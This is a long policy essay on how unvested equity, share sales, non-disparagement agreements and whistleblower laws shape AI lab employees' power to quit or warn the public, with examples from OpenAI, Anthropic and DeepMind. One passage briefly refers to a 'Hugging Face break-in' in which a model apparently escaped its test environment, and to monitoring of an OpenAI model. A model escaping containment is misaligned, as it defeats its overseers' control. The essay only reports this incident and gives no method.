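Only unvested equity gives an employee a reason to stay, because the employee keeps vested shares after resigning (unless the company finds a way to threaten them). But both kinds lose value when the company does, so anyone who holds either has an interest in the company's valuation until they sell.

| What the employee has | Lost by resigning? | Loses value with the company? |
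|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Yes | Yes |
| A promised cash retention grant | Yes | No, unless the company cannot pay |
| Vested shares, unsold | No | Yes |
| Cash from shares already sold | No | No |

If delaying a model cut the lab's value by 10%, a researcher with $4.5 million in vested shares and $7.5 million in unvested ones would lose $1.2 million by staying through the delay. A colleague with the same grant who resigned last week, keeping only the vested shares, would still lose $450,000. If the researcher who stayed had already sold all the vested shares, he or she would lose $750,000.

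A financial interest in the company's value may not influence a single employee's behaviour much. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) points out that one rank-and-file worker's conduct has a trivial effect on a company's value, so it is unclear whether stock options align such workers' behaviour with shareholders' interests. It gives reducing staff turnover as another possible reason for granting them. But several hundred employees threatening to resign together can move the valuation a great deal, and perhaps so can a well-known researcher with an alarming story. Employees in those cases have to consider how their actions would affect the value of their own shares.

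A financial stake in a company's valuation can make employees more willing to threaten to leave. In November 2023, with a tender offer pending, it gave OpenAI's staff a reason to threaten to quit after the board fired Altman. If the board had kept Altman and ordered a long pause in development, the same stake would have given them a reason to resist the pause. Forfeiture makes leaving for any reason more expensive, whereas a stake in the valuation mainly favours demands that would make the company worth more.

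According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Most of these employees will still have a large stake in the share price through their other stock.

### What executives did when their options vested early

It is hard to measure how well unvested pay retains people, because companies may impose longer vesting periods when they most fear losing staff. A comparison between companies could then make vesting look ineffective even if it works. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) uses a change in American accounting rules to get around this problem in a study of executives.

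From 2005, a rule called FAS 123-R required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. To avoid the expense, 723 companies let their executives' options vest immediately. This brought vesting forward by 19 months on average and let a departing chief executive keep another $0.8 million in options, about as much as a year's equity pay.

The deadline fell in 2005 for companies whose financial years ended between June and December, and in 2006 for those whose years ended between January and May. Companies had chosen their year-ends long before and for other reasons, and the two groups had the same turnover until the rule took effect. Departures then rose at companies with the 2005 deadline, and a year later at those with the 2006 deadline.

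Jochem and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early, roughly a typical difference between companies, raised the yearly rate of voluntary departures among chief executives from 5% to 21.2%. Among top executives more broadly, the rate rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. Chief executives were more likely to leave if their options would otherwise have taken longer to vest or if their unvested options were worth more, as one would expect if the options had been keeping them at the company.

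The 2015 version of the paper also found that accelerated vesting led whole teams of top executives to leave high-performing companies. Outside directors, who had little unvested equity, were no more likely to leave than before. Some of the departing executives took time off from management, which suggests that unvested pay had been keeping some people who had no rival offer. These executives are the study's closest comparison to researchers who would leave without another job to go to.

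The companies' response gives less support to the idea that exit disciplines leaders. After losing an executive, they raised the pay of the executives who remained by 11% on average, compared with similar companies that had lost none, and paid new chief executives 32% more. The 2015 version reports larger raises where a competitor had poached the executive. The companies learned what their executives could earn elsewhere and paid them accordingly. A frontier lab that loses researchers over a safety decision could likewise raise pay without changing the decision.

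### Ordinary employees often wait and then leave

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, found a weaker and mostly temporary effect among ordinary staff. They followed employment at many workplaces after companies made large grants of stock options to a broad group of employees. Turnover fell by about 2% of employment a year while the options vested, typically over three years, but 87% of that reduction reversed in the year after vesting.

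Aldatmaz and colleagues write that equity plans "delay, instead of prevent, turnover". Suppose a company with 1,000 employees normally loses 200 a year. After a grant, it loses 180 in each of the next three years, keeping 60 people who would otherwise have left, but about 252 leave in the fourth year. Over the four years, about 792 people leave instead of 800.

The option grants reduced turnover only when the stock market performed well afterwards. This makes it more likely that the options caused the reduction, since an option to buy shares at last year's price is worth little if the price has fallen. An earlier version of the paper, *The Option To Quit* (2014), found a larger effect at market leaders.

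In *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026) tracked individual employees around vesting dates whose timing was partly random. They found that employees with options were 88% to 239% more likely to quit shortly after a vesting date. The options had delayed their departure by three to five months on average. The pattern appeared only among people who left voluntarily, and it was stronger when their unexercised options were worth more.

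Stock options may also change where people go. Chila and Devarakonda (2024) argue that granting options to employees below executive level makes them less likely to move to another employer but more likely to leave and start a company. If that holds for AI, unvested equity might do more to keep researchers from joining existing labs than to keep them from starting new ones.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

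Frontier labs have several features that made unvested pay effective in these studies. They lead their market, their valuations have risen quickly and their researchers have a lot left to vest. A chief executive in Jochem and colleagues' sample kept an extra $0.8 million, while the researcher in the example above would forfeit more than nine times that by resigning.

Leading researchers have unusually good outside offers, and rivals routinely compensate them for the pay they forfeit by leaving. Executives of listed companies could sell their shares once they vested, but employees of a private lab may have to wait years after vesting to get any cash. Jochem and colleagues warned in 2015 that their estimate applies to companies that accelerated vesting because of the accounting deadline, and might not hold for companies that would never have done so. None of these studies recorded whether people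 wanted to leave over a decision they thought was wrong. An employee who believes that a model could kill people may care less about a vesting date than an executive choosing between jobs at two retailers does.

The rush to leave after vesting may also be smaller at a lab that keeps making new grants. Suppose it gives a researcher $4 million every year, with each grant vesting over four years, and the share price stays level. From the fourth year on, the unvested total is $10 million just after each new grant and $6 million just before the next, so a researcher who leaves always forfeits at least $6 million. A large retention grant with a single payment date no longer gives an employee a reason to stay once it has been paid. If many employees have the same date, they all become cheaper to recruit at once, and a collective threat to leave might be easier to organise than at any time in the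 previous two years.

A short delay also harms the check more than it harms the employee. If a researcher postpones resigning by four months to collect a payment, the lab still loses the researcher, but by then it may have released the model the researcher objected to. The contest over Altman lasted only five days. Leaders have most reason to fear departures while they are still deciding, and employees waiting for a vesting date are least likely to leave then. Those employees can still say they will leave in the spring, but an executive may reasonably expect them to have calmed down or accepted another grant by then.

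### What the labs have paid to keep people

Labs seldom disclose individual retention awards or counteroffers, so the evidence about them comes mostly from averages and from departures that made the news. Fortune reported in February 2026 that stock pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee. That was about six times Google's average when it went public, adjusted for inflation, and the total equaled 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue. Fortune interpreted the pay as an effort to retain staff whom Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google were trying to poach, though stock on this scale also helps with recruitment.

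OpenAI's UK arm had 110 employees on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, about £2.3 million each, mostly on salaries and share awards, according to its accounts, as reported by Ingham (2026) in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. Labs have also competed for recruits by shortening the wait before equity begins to vest. OpenAI cut that wait from 12 months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

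Money on this scale has not kept everyone from leaving. Axios reports that Meta spent heavily to recruit leading researchers to its superintelligence group, and that several soon left, some for OpenAI. Google lost Shazeer and Jumper despite having as much money as any company in the industry. Axios adds that companies can end up paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small group of people. Such stories overstate how weak retention pay is, because researchers who turn down recruiters to keep their unvested equity go unreported.

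Unvested equity keeps people at a company only if they expect to do worse elsewhere. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* says that "almost every AI startup looks like a gold mine", so a founder who gives up one stake can quickly acquire another. For example, Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines a year after it raised $2 billion. Investors had been urged to demand stricter retention terms from founders, but founders instead gained more chances to sell their shares early.

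High pay may also change who works at a lab. Dario Amodei has expressed concern about recruits joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission, a source told Axios, and some researchers have wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing. People who join for the money will presumably be less willing to forfeit it by quitting in protest. If a lab recruits many of them, its staff could become more tolerant of bad decisions even if its equity terms never change.

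### Do share sales set employees free?

A common reply is that employees no longer have to choose between their principles and their money, because they can sell their shares. They have had chances to sell. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. In August, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion in shares from its employees, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, five months before Anthropic.

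A sale doesn't change what an employee forfeits by leaving, but it can make that loss matter less. Someone whose only wealth is $4.5 million in vested shares would nearly triple it by staying for another $7.5 million. Someone with $44 million would add only about 17%. The average Anthropic employee has roughly that much, since about 5,300 of them reportedly held $232 billion in equity after the listing, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Early employees presumably have far more than recent recruits, which would put many employees well below the average. But a good number could now take a job at a nonprofit without the lower salary affecting how they live.

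People who could afford to stop collecting equity still have a reason to continue if they fear their careers won't last. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity ask surprisingly often what would happen if their lucrative careers ended. Some founders also want to make their money before AI threatens their own jobs.

Letting employees sell shares can also help a private lab keep them. An employee who needs cash for a house might otherwise leave for a listed company, whose shares are easy to sell. A tender offer, which a source quoted by Wilson describes as "just a release valve for liquidity", removes that reason to resign.

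So far, sales have reduced employees' financial interest in the valuation only slightly. The $14 billion that staff of both companies had raised by June is a small fraction of what Anthropic's employees alone still held in November. The Anthropic employees who kept their shares during the tender offer did well, but until the listing they also had more to lose from any public dispute that might have damaged it.

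### Is the next sale always a reason to wait?

The counter-argument is that each sale gives employees another date to wait for. After the tender offer, they can wait for the listing, and then for lock-ups to expire. MarketWatch reports that about 303 million Anthropic shares become saleable on 15 December 2026, another 303 million on 5 January, 353 million on 19 January and 353 million on 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after the company publishes its annual results. These totals include investors' shares. Before the listing, Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

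People do wait to sell, as the argument says, but they don't have to stay in the job to do so. Former employees could sell on Anthropic's first day of trading alongside current ones. Lock-ups generally bind both, so an employee who resigns in December keeps the vested shares and can sell them when everyone else does. The lock-up does give that person a reason to avoid anything that might lower the share price before February, such as making a public accusation.

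Private companies have more control, because they decide who can take part in a tender offer. If a lab admits only current employees, someone who resigns a month before the sale may own shares worth millions and have no buyer for them. How much this deters people from leaving depends on how often sales occur. Missing a sale is an inconvenience when the lab holds one every six months, but employees who expect only one large sale before a listing that may never happen could lose their best chance of getting any money. OpenAI's employees were closer to the second situation in 2023 than they are now.

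Employees who wait also risk a fall in the share price. Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who had kept them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $88.30 two days later, 21% lower. A deeper fall would hurt employees but might make it easier for them to leave. If the shares in the example fell back to their original price, the researcher's unvested equity would drop from $7.5 million to $2.5 million, and a nonprofit job would again be worth taking for someone who valued leaving at $3 million.

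The prospect of a sale does not keep everybody either, as Coxon resigned from Anthropic about two months before the listing. Departures after the lock-ups expire during 2027 will provide better evidence than any single case. If many employees leave Anthropic soon after they can sell, illiquid shares were keeping them there, even though they would have kept those shares if they had resigned earlier. If they leave mainly after vesting dates, the prospect of forfeiting unvested equity was the stronger reason to stay. Where they go will matter just as much, because a researcher's move to OpenAI with a make-whole grant shows only that a rival was willing to replace the forfeited pay.

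## Can people who leave tell the public why?

People who leave a frontier lab can usually give their opinion of it, but confidentiality agreements stop them from publishing most of the evidence. Until May 2024, many of OpenAI's former staff could not even criticise the company, because they had signed exit agreements that forbade it for life. Legislators, customers and possible recruits can pressure a lab after a resignation only if they learn what was wrong.

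### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, with no end date. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage of the Vox report that Futurism quoted.

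Under the agreement's broad terms, signatories promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" meant to harm OpenAI's reputation, and accepted liability for any damages the company suffered if they did. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post that reproduces the wording, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed.

Documents that Vox published a few days later show how OpenAI obtained the signatures. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their vested units. In two cases the deadline was seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the units and warned instead that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers. Those offers were the only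 practical way for most staff to turn units into cash, so being excluded from them was nearly as serious as losing the units.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI reversed its policy within a week of Piper's first report. Altman apologised on 18 May, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that colleagues had noticed it about a month earlier. But Altman's signature was on documents from April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it, and Kwon had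 signed a separation letter containing the 60-day deadline. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Such mutual promises are more likely in individually negotiated settlements, so the exception may have covered some senior people whose views would have been especially informative.

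The release did not immediately free everyone to speak. The email one former employee received lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so that person said nothing in public until OpenAI gave permission. Another doubted that an informal email could change a contract that required both parties to sign any amendment. OpenAI had not promised that critics could sell shares in every future tender offer, though it said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked.

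The reversal probably came about partly because of Kokotajlo's refusal, the press coverage, and anger among current employees, who could all expect to face the same papers when they left. The leadership had reason to fear that staff and recruits would stop treating vested equity as theirs.

### How a threat to vested equity differs from forfeiture

Employees who leave forfeit their unvested equity, whatever they say afterwards. OpenAI also threatened to take vested equity from departing employees who would not promise to keep quiet.

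The table covers the earlier example of the researcher with the $4 million grant, which vests over four years, assuming that the share price has tripled and stays at that level.

| Time of resignation | Forfeited by leaving | Also at risk for refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| After 18 months | $7.5 million | $4.5 million |
| After three years | $3 million | $9 million |
| After four years | None | $12 million |

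A threat to vested equity becomes a stronger deterrent as more of a grant vests, unlike the ordinary forfeiture of unvested equity, which becomes a weaker one. The threat most affects long-serving employees, who are likely to know the most about how the company makes decisions.

A rival lab is also less likely to cover the loss of vested equity. Labs offer make-whole grants to replace unvested equity because they could not otherwise hire people who hold a lot of it. But a recruit can keep vested equity by signing the exit agreement and still take the new job, so the rival has little reason to compensate someone who refuses to sign in order to stay free to criticise. The threat of losing vested equity therefore discourages employees from explaining why they left, even though it doesn't stop them from leaving.

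Exit agreements that discourage people from speaking also make silence misleading. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who leave a lab have serious concerns about safety. If they are free to speak and 18 of them do, 12 of the 82 who stay silent have such concerns, or about 15%. If exit agreements reduce the number who speak to two, 28 of the 98 who stay silent have such concerns, or about 29%. Outsiders who don't know about the agreements would assume that the share of silent leavers with concerns is about half what it really is. OpenAI's secrecy clause kept its agreements hidden from outsiders.

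### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because these mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

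The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff discuss risks openly as long as staff protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

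OpenAI had already conceded much of the first request. The last is the hardest for any company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and what the employee disclosed might help competitors or attackers. But a company that refuses this request can ignore an internal warning and also keep the public from hearing it.

### Whom the law protects

The table compares the main protections. The American federal measure is still only a bill.

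| Measure | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53 and dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power to act |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company with power to act |
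| The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, as applied to its AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 | Workers | Illegal conduct and dangers to health or safety, among other things | The employer, regulators and, under stricter conditions, others |

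SB 53 matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer with no responsibility for safety who comes across an alarming test result would have to rely on older laws that protect reports of illegal conduct.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would cover more people and less serious dangers. An employee punished for a protected report could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to court if the department did not decide within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No employment contract or arbitration clause could waive these rights. The bill's sponsor, Republican senator Chuck Grassley, had earlier written to Altman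 about OpenAI's restrictive agreements, according to Grassley's office.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has often written whistleblower laws for particular industries, beginning with nuclear energy in 1978. PolicySoup, which tracks legislation, lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as still with the Senate committee that received it in May 2025, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote.

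Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to go further, use the Hugging Face break-in to show gaps in whistleblower protection. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and had told a government agency. The harm would probably have fallen below SB 53's threshold, and the employee might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking.

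The EU's directive operates through the laws of its member states and is most useful to staff employed there. It lets someone go public if authorities fail to act on a report or if the public is in imminent danger, an option that neither SB 53 nor the American bill provides. DeepMind's London employees depend on the British act, which already covers dangers that are not illegal.

Even a protected employee may struggle to show that a dismissal was retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which account is right.

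### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

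The Wall Street Journal reported that the three safety researchers OpenAI fired had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). OpenAI itself was less specific. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct.

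The three said OpenAI had given them different reasons for their firings. Korbak was told in person, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

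On 8 October they published a four-page letter warning that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking concerns to The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring and to honour its commitment to give outside auditors access, because they feared it would use the dismissals to abandon that commitment.

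OpenAI denied this. In a memo the company gave to NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

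The public evidence does not settle the dispute. An employee whose job is to brief an auditor can still share more than the company has agreed to, and a company can interpret its rules strictly to get rid of a critic. OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations, and the three could hardly clear themselves by publishing everything they told METR, since some of it was presumably confidential.

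It is also unclear whether a whistleblower law would have covered conversations with METR, which is neither a regulator nor part of OpenAI. The researchers' protection was the company's permission to talk, and they and the company disagree about what it allowed. Whoever is right, employees who are unsure what they may say have reason to tell auditors less than they are allowed to. Curi took the dismissals as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent.

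### What a former employee can disclose

Former employees who have not signed a non-disparagement clause can generally criticise a lab's public conduct, give their opinion of its leaders and say in general terms why they left. Confidentiality agreements typically forbid them from publishing internal test results, details of unreleased models or colleagues' messages. The law may let former employees report some of this to a regulator, but the public would not necessarily hear about it.

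A former OpenAI employee who had signed the exit agreement and later worked at METR thought that confidentiality agreements suppressed more criticism about safety than non-disparagement clauses did. Any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab could break a confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause further restricted only criticism based on public information. The same person, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, added that labs can discourage critics informally, such as by becoming less willing to collaborate with them or by making life harder for their friends who still work there.

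A researcher who resigns because executives cut a safety test short might write only that they had "lost confidence in the company's direction". Someone who had lost an argument about research priorities or computing time could write the same sentence. Others may be vague out of politeness, or because they hope to return.

In the earlier example, 30 of the 100 leavers have serious concerns about safety. If 15 of those 30 and 30 of the other 70 publish vague statements, 15 of the 45 statements come from people with serious concerns. Reading one should therefore raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that its author has such concerns only from 30% to 33%. If six of the 30 and only one of the other 70 make a specific claim that others can check, reading one of those claims should raise the estimate from 30% to 86%.

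Giving up money makes a statement more believable. By risking nearly $2 million, Kokotajlo gave outsiders good reason to think that he was sincere, but they still could not tell what he had seen or whether he had interpreted it correctly. A regulator could check a leaver's claim without making confidential material public, provided the leaver can lawfully identify the test or decision to examine and the regulator has the power to demand the records.

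## Does high mobility strengthen the check or remove it?

High mobility makes threats to leave more credible, but it also makes it easier for critics to leave before they have changed anything. In AI, the second effect seems to have been at least as strong as the first. Researchers constantly move between labs, and few of the best-known moves of 2026 were publicly linked to how a lab was governed.

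### How easy movement puts pressure on leaders

Executives have more reason to listen to a researcher's objections if they know the researcher could start work at a rival next month. Easy movement also lets researchers choose between labs on grounds other than pay. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic to do a similar safety job, Fortune (2024) took the move as a sign that labs might increasingly have to compete for staff by showing a commitment to safety.

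Anthropic's high staff retention gives this some support. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* calls it notable because Dario Amodei was unwilling to match Meta's salary offers. Something other than salary must have kept Anthropic's staff, but this may have been the rapidly rising price of their equity as well as the company's values.

Losing famous researchers can also hurt a listed company immediately. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, and John Jumper announced within 48 hours of each other that they were leaving. Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the news. Executives have good reason to avoid a repeat. But investors were worried that Google would fall behind in the AI race, so they were pressing it to keep its stars and move faster, which differs from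 what a safety researcher would demand.

### How exit can drain voice

Hirschman worried in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines. They would also have complained the loudest if they had stayed. Their departure leaves managers with the members who mind the decline least.

The earlier petition example shows how much a few departures can matter. Once everyone had a guaranteed job elsewhere, ten of the lab's 100 researchers signed immediately, and the letter eventually collected 95 signatures. Suppose those ten had instead taken other jobs, one at a time, over the previous year. Each of the remaining 90 would wait for at least five signatures before signing, so nobody would sign, even though 85 of them signed when the ten were there. If only five of the ten had left, the other five would have signed and the letter would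 still have reached 90 signatures.

High mobility causes a lab to lose its critics only if the strongest critics are also the people who can move most easily. Some of the most sought-after researchers have no complaint about their employer, and some of the most worried employees work in policy or security, where rivals may offer them less money. A lab might therefore lose many researchers without losing its critics.

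Leaving for another lab also does little to change the industry as a whole. A move from a careless lab to a careful one is an improvement because it helps the careful lab gain ground, but if the two labs behave alike, the same people build much the same systems as before. Axios suggests that AI founders abandon their companies so readily partly because the labs' products are so similar that competing and collaborating can be hard to tell apart.

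Even when the labs differ, the way employees sort themselves among them can make matters worse. If safety-minded researchers gather at the most careful lab, the other labs lose the employees most likely to object, and a disaster at any one of those labs could harm everyone.

Leaders who face constant turnover also learn to cope with it. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that analyses employment data, reports that human resources and recruiting staff make up 9.2% of the workforce at six AI labs, a higher share than at the technology giants. A lab that hires on this scale can routinely replace a critic who leaves, though finding someone who knows as much may take longer.

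The labour economist Richard Freeman tested a related part of Hirschman's theory in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market* (1980). Using several large American data sets, he found that unionised workers quit less often and stayed in their jobs longer than comparable non-union workers, after allowing for differences in pay. He attributed much of this to grievance procedures, which let workers contest a decision without resigning.

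If this carries over to AI, some researchers who now leave would stay and object if they had a formal way to do so. The union that DeepMind's London staff are considering would be a good test. But Freeman studied workers whose unions could bargain over pay and discipline, and few of them had offers of millions of dollars from rival employers. Workers who already expect to stay may also be more willing to organise a union, which would explain part of the difference.

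### When departures encouraged protest

Hirschman revised his account after East Germany collapsed. For most of the country's forty years, leaving for West Germany and protesting at home had been alternatives, and each person who left was one fewer to protest. But in 1989 people fled in large numbers while the demonstrations grew, and the two together brought down the government, as Hirschman (1993) describes in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Detlef Pollack, a Leipzig sociologist who saw the events firsthand, had pointed out that they contradicted Hirschman's model.

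Some demonstrators in Leipzig shouted that they wanted to get out, and others shouted that they were staying. Activists later told Hirschman that the second slogan could mean "we're staying even though we don't like it" or, addressed to the authorities, "you won't get rid of us". Those who had decided to stay were using other people's departure to strengthen their own protest.

Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006) presents another theory of how leaving affects collective action, based on the same events. Departures can encourage collective action by showing discontented people that others feel the same way, but they can also hinder it by breaking up the groups of friends and colleagues through which people organise.

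The petition example can include both effects. Suppose the ten departures alarm the remaining 90 researchers so much that each of them needs five fewer signatures before joining. Ten people now sign at once, 30 more follow, and signing continues until the letter has 85 signatures instead of none. Ten departures on the same day, with a public explanation, might cause that much alarm, but ten quiet departures spread over a year probably would not.

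Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had some of this effect. Evan Hubinger, an experienced safety researcher still at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Joe Benton, who had left the company's safety team two weeks earlier, had planned to write about that decision later but did so that week because of Coxon. Their views were not new, but the resignation gave them an occasion to state them.

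The comparison with East Germany is limited because a lab that keeps hiring can come fairly close to replacing its staff, which no government can do with its people. Bertolt Brecht joked about a government doing so in a poem that Hirschman cites, asking whether it would be simpler to dissolve the people and elect another.

### How many people move, and where

Turnover at the labs is lower than the headlines suggest. SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to TechRepublic, these recruits joined between 2021 and early 2023, so the figures mostly predate the bidding wars of 2025 and 2026.

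If the losses were spread evenly over two years, Anthropic lost about 11% of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%. SignalFire estimated in 2026 that yearly attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies is about 9%, but that figure includes long-serving employees, who usually leave less often than recent recruits. Anthropic and DeepMind therefore do not look unusual. Most employees stay, although a few famous ones move often.

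Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost 11 times as likely in the case of DeepMind, according to SignalFire data reported by Fortune (2025). SignalFire's researchers thought this was partly to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

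These ratios reflect hiring as much as loyalty. If two labs each lose 100 of their 1,000 researchers in a year, and one hires 200 people while the other hires 2,200, their ratios of hires to departures are 2 and 22. Anthropic still seems to keep its staff better after a rough correction using Zeki's growth figures. If research and engineering staff grew in 2025 at their usual recent rates, 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%.

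Rapid growth may weaken employee voice more than departures do. A group that grows by 152% in a year ends it with about 60% newcomers. Newcomers were not there when the lab made its earlier promises, they know fewer colleagues, and most of their equity has yet to vest.

According to Zeki's data, 25% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. So at least three in five joined a direct competitor.

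DeepMind is a useful test because many of the people who left disliked one of its policies. Current and former staff told Nolan that the lab had shifted from open-ended science to improving and selling Gemini. In April 2025 the Financial Times had reported that DeepMind was reviewing papers more strictly and holding some back for six months. Zeki found that hiring and retention worsened at about the same time. But staff also blamed rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, so the policy was only one cause.

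Google nevertheless kept going in the direction they disliked. By July 2026 it had reassigned most of the people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, some of them to Gemini projects. Thirteen of the paper's 29 authors have left. The leadership seems to have been willing to lose some scientists in order to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why the best-known researchers moved

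Anthropic's founders had a governance reason for leaving OpenAI. Later moves between labs mostly did not.

| Move | Reason given publicly | A governance reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues leave OpenAI and found Anthropic, 2020–21 | A different view of how to build AI safely | Yes |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz go from Thinking Machines to OpenAI, January 2026 | None reported from them | No |
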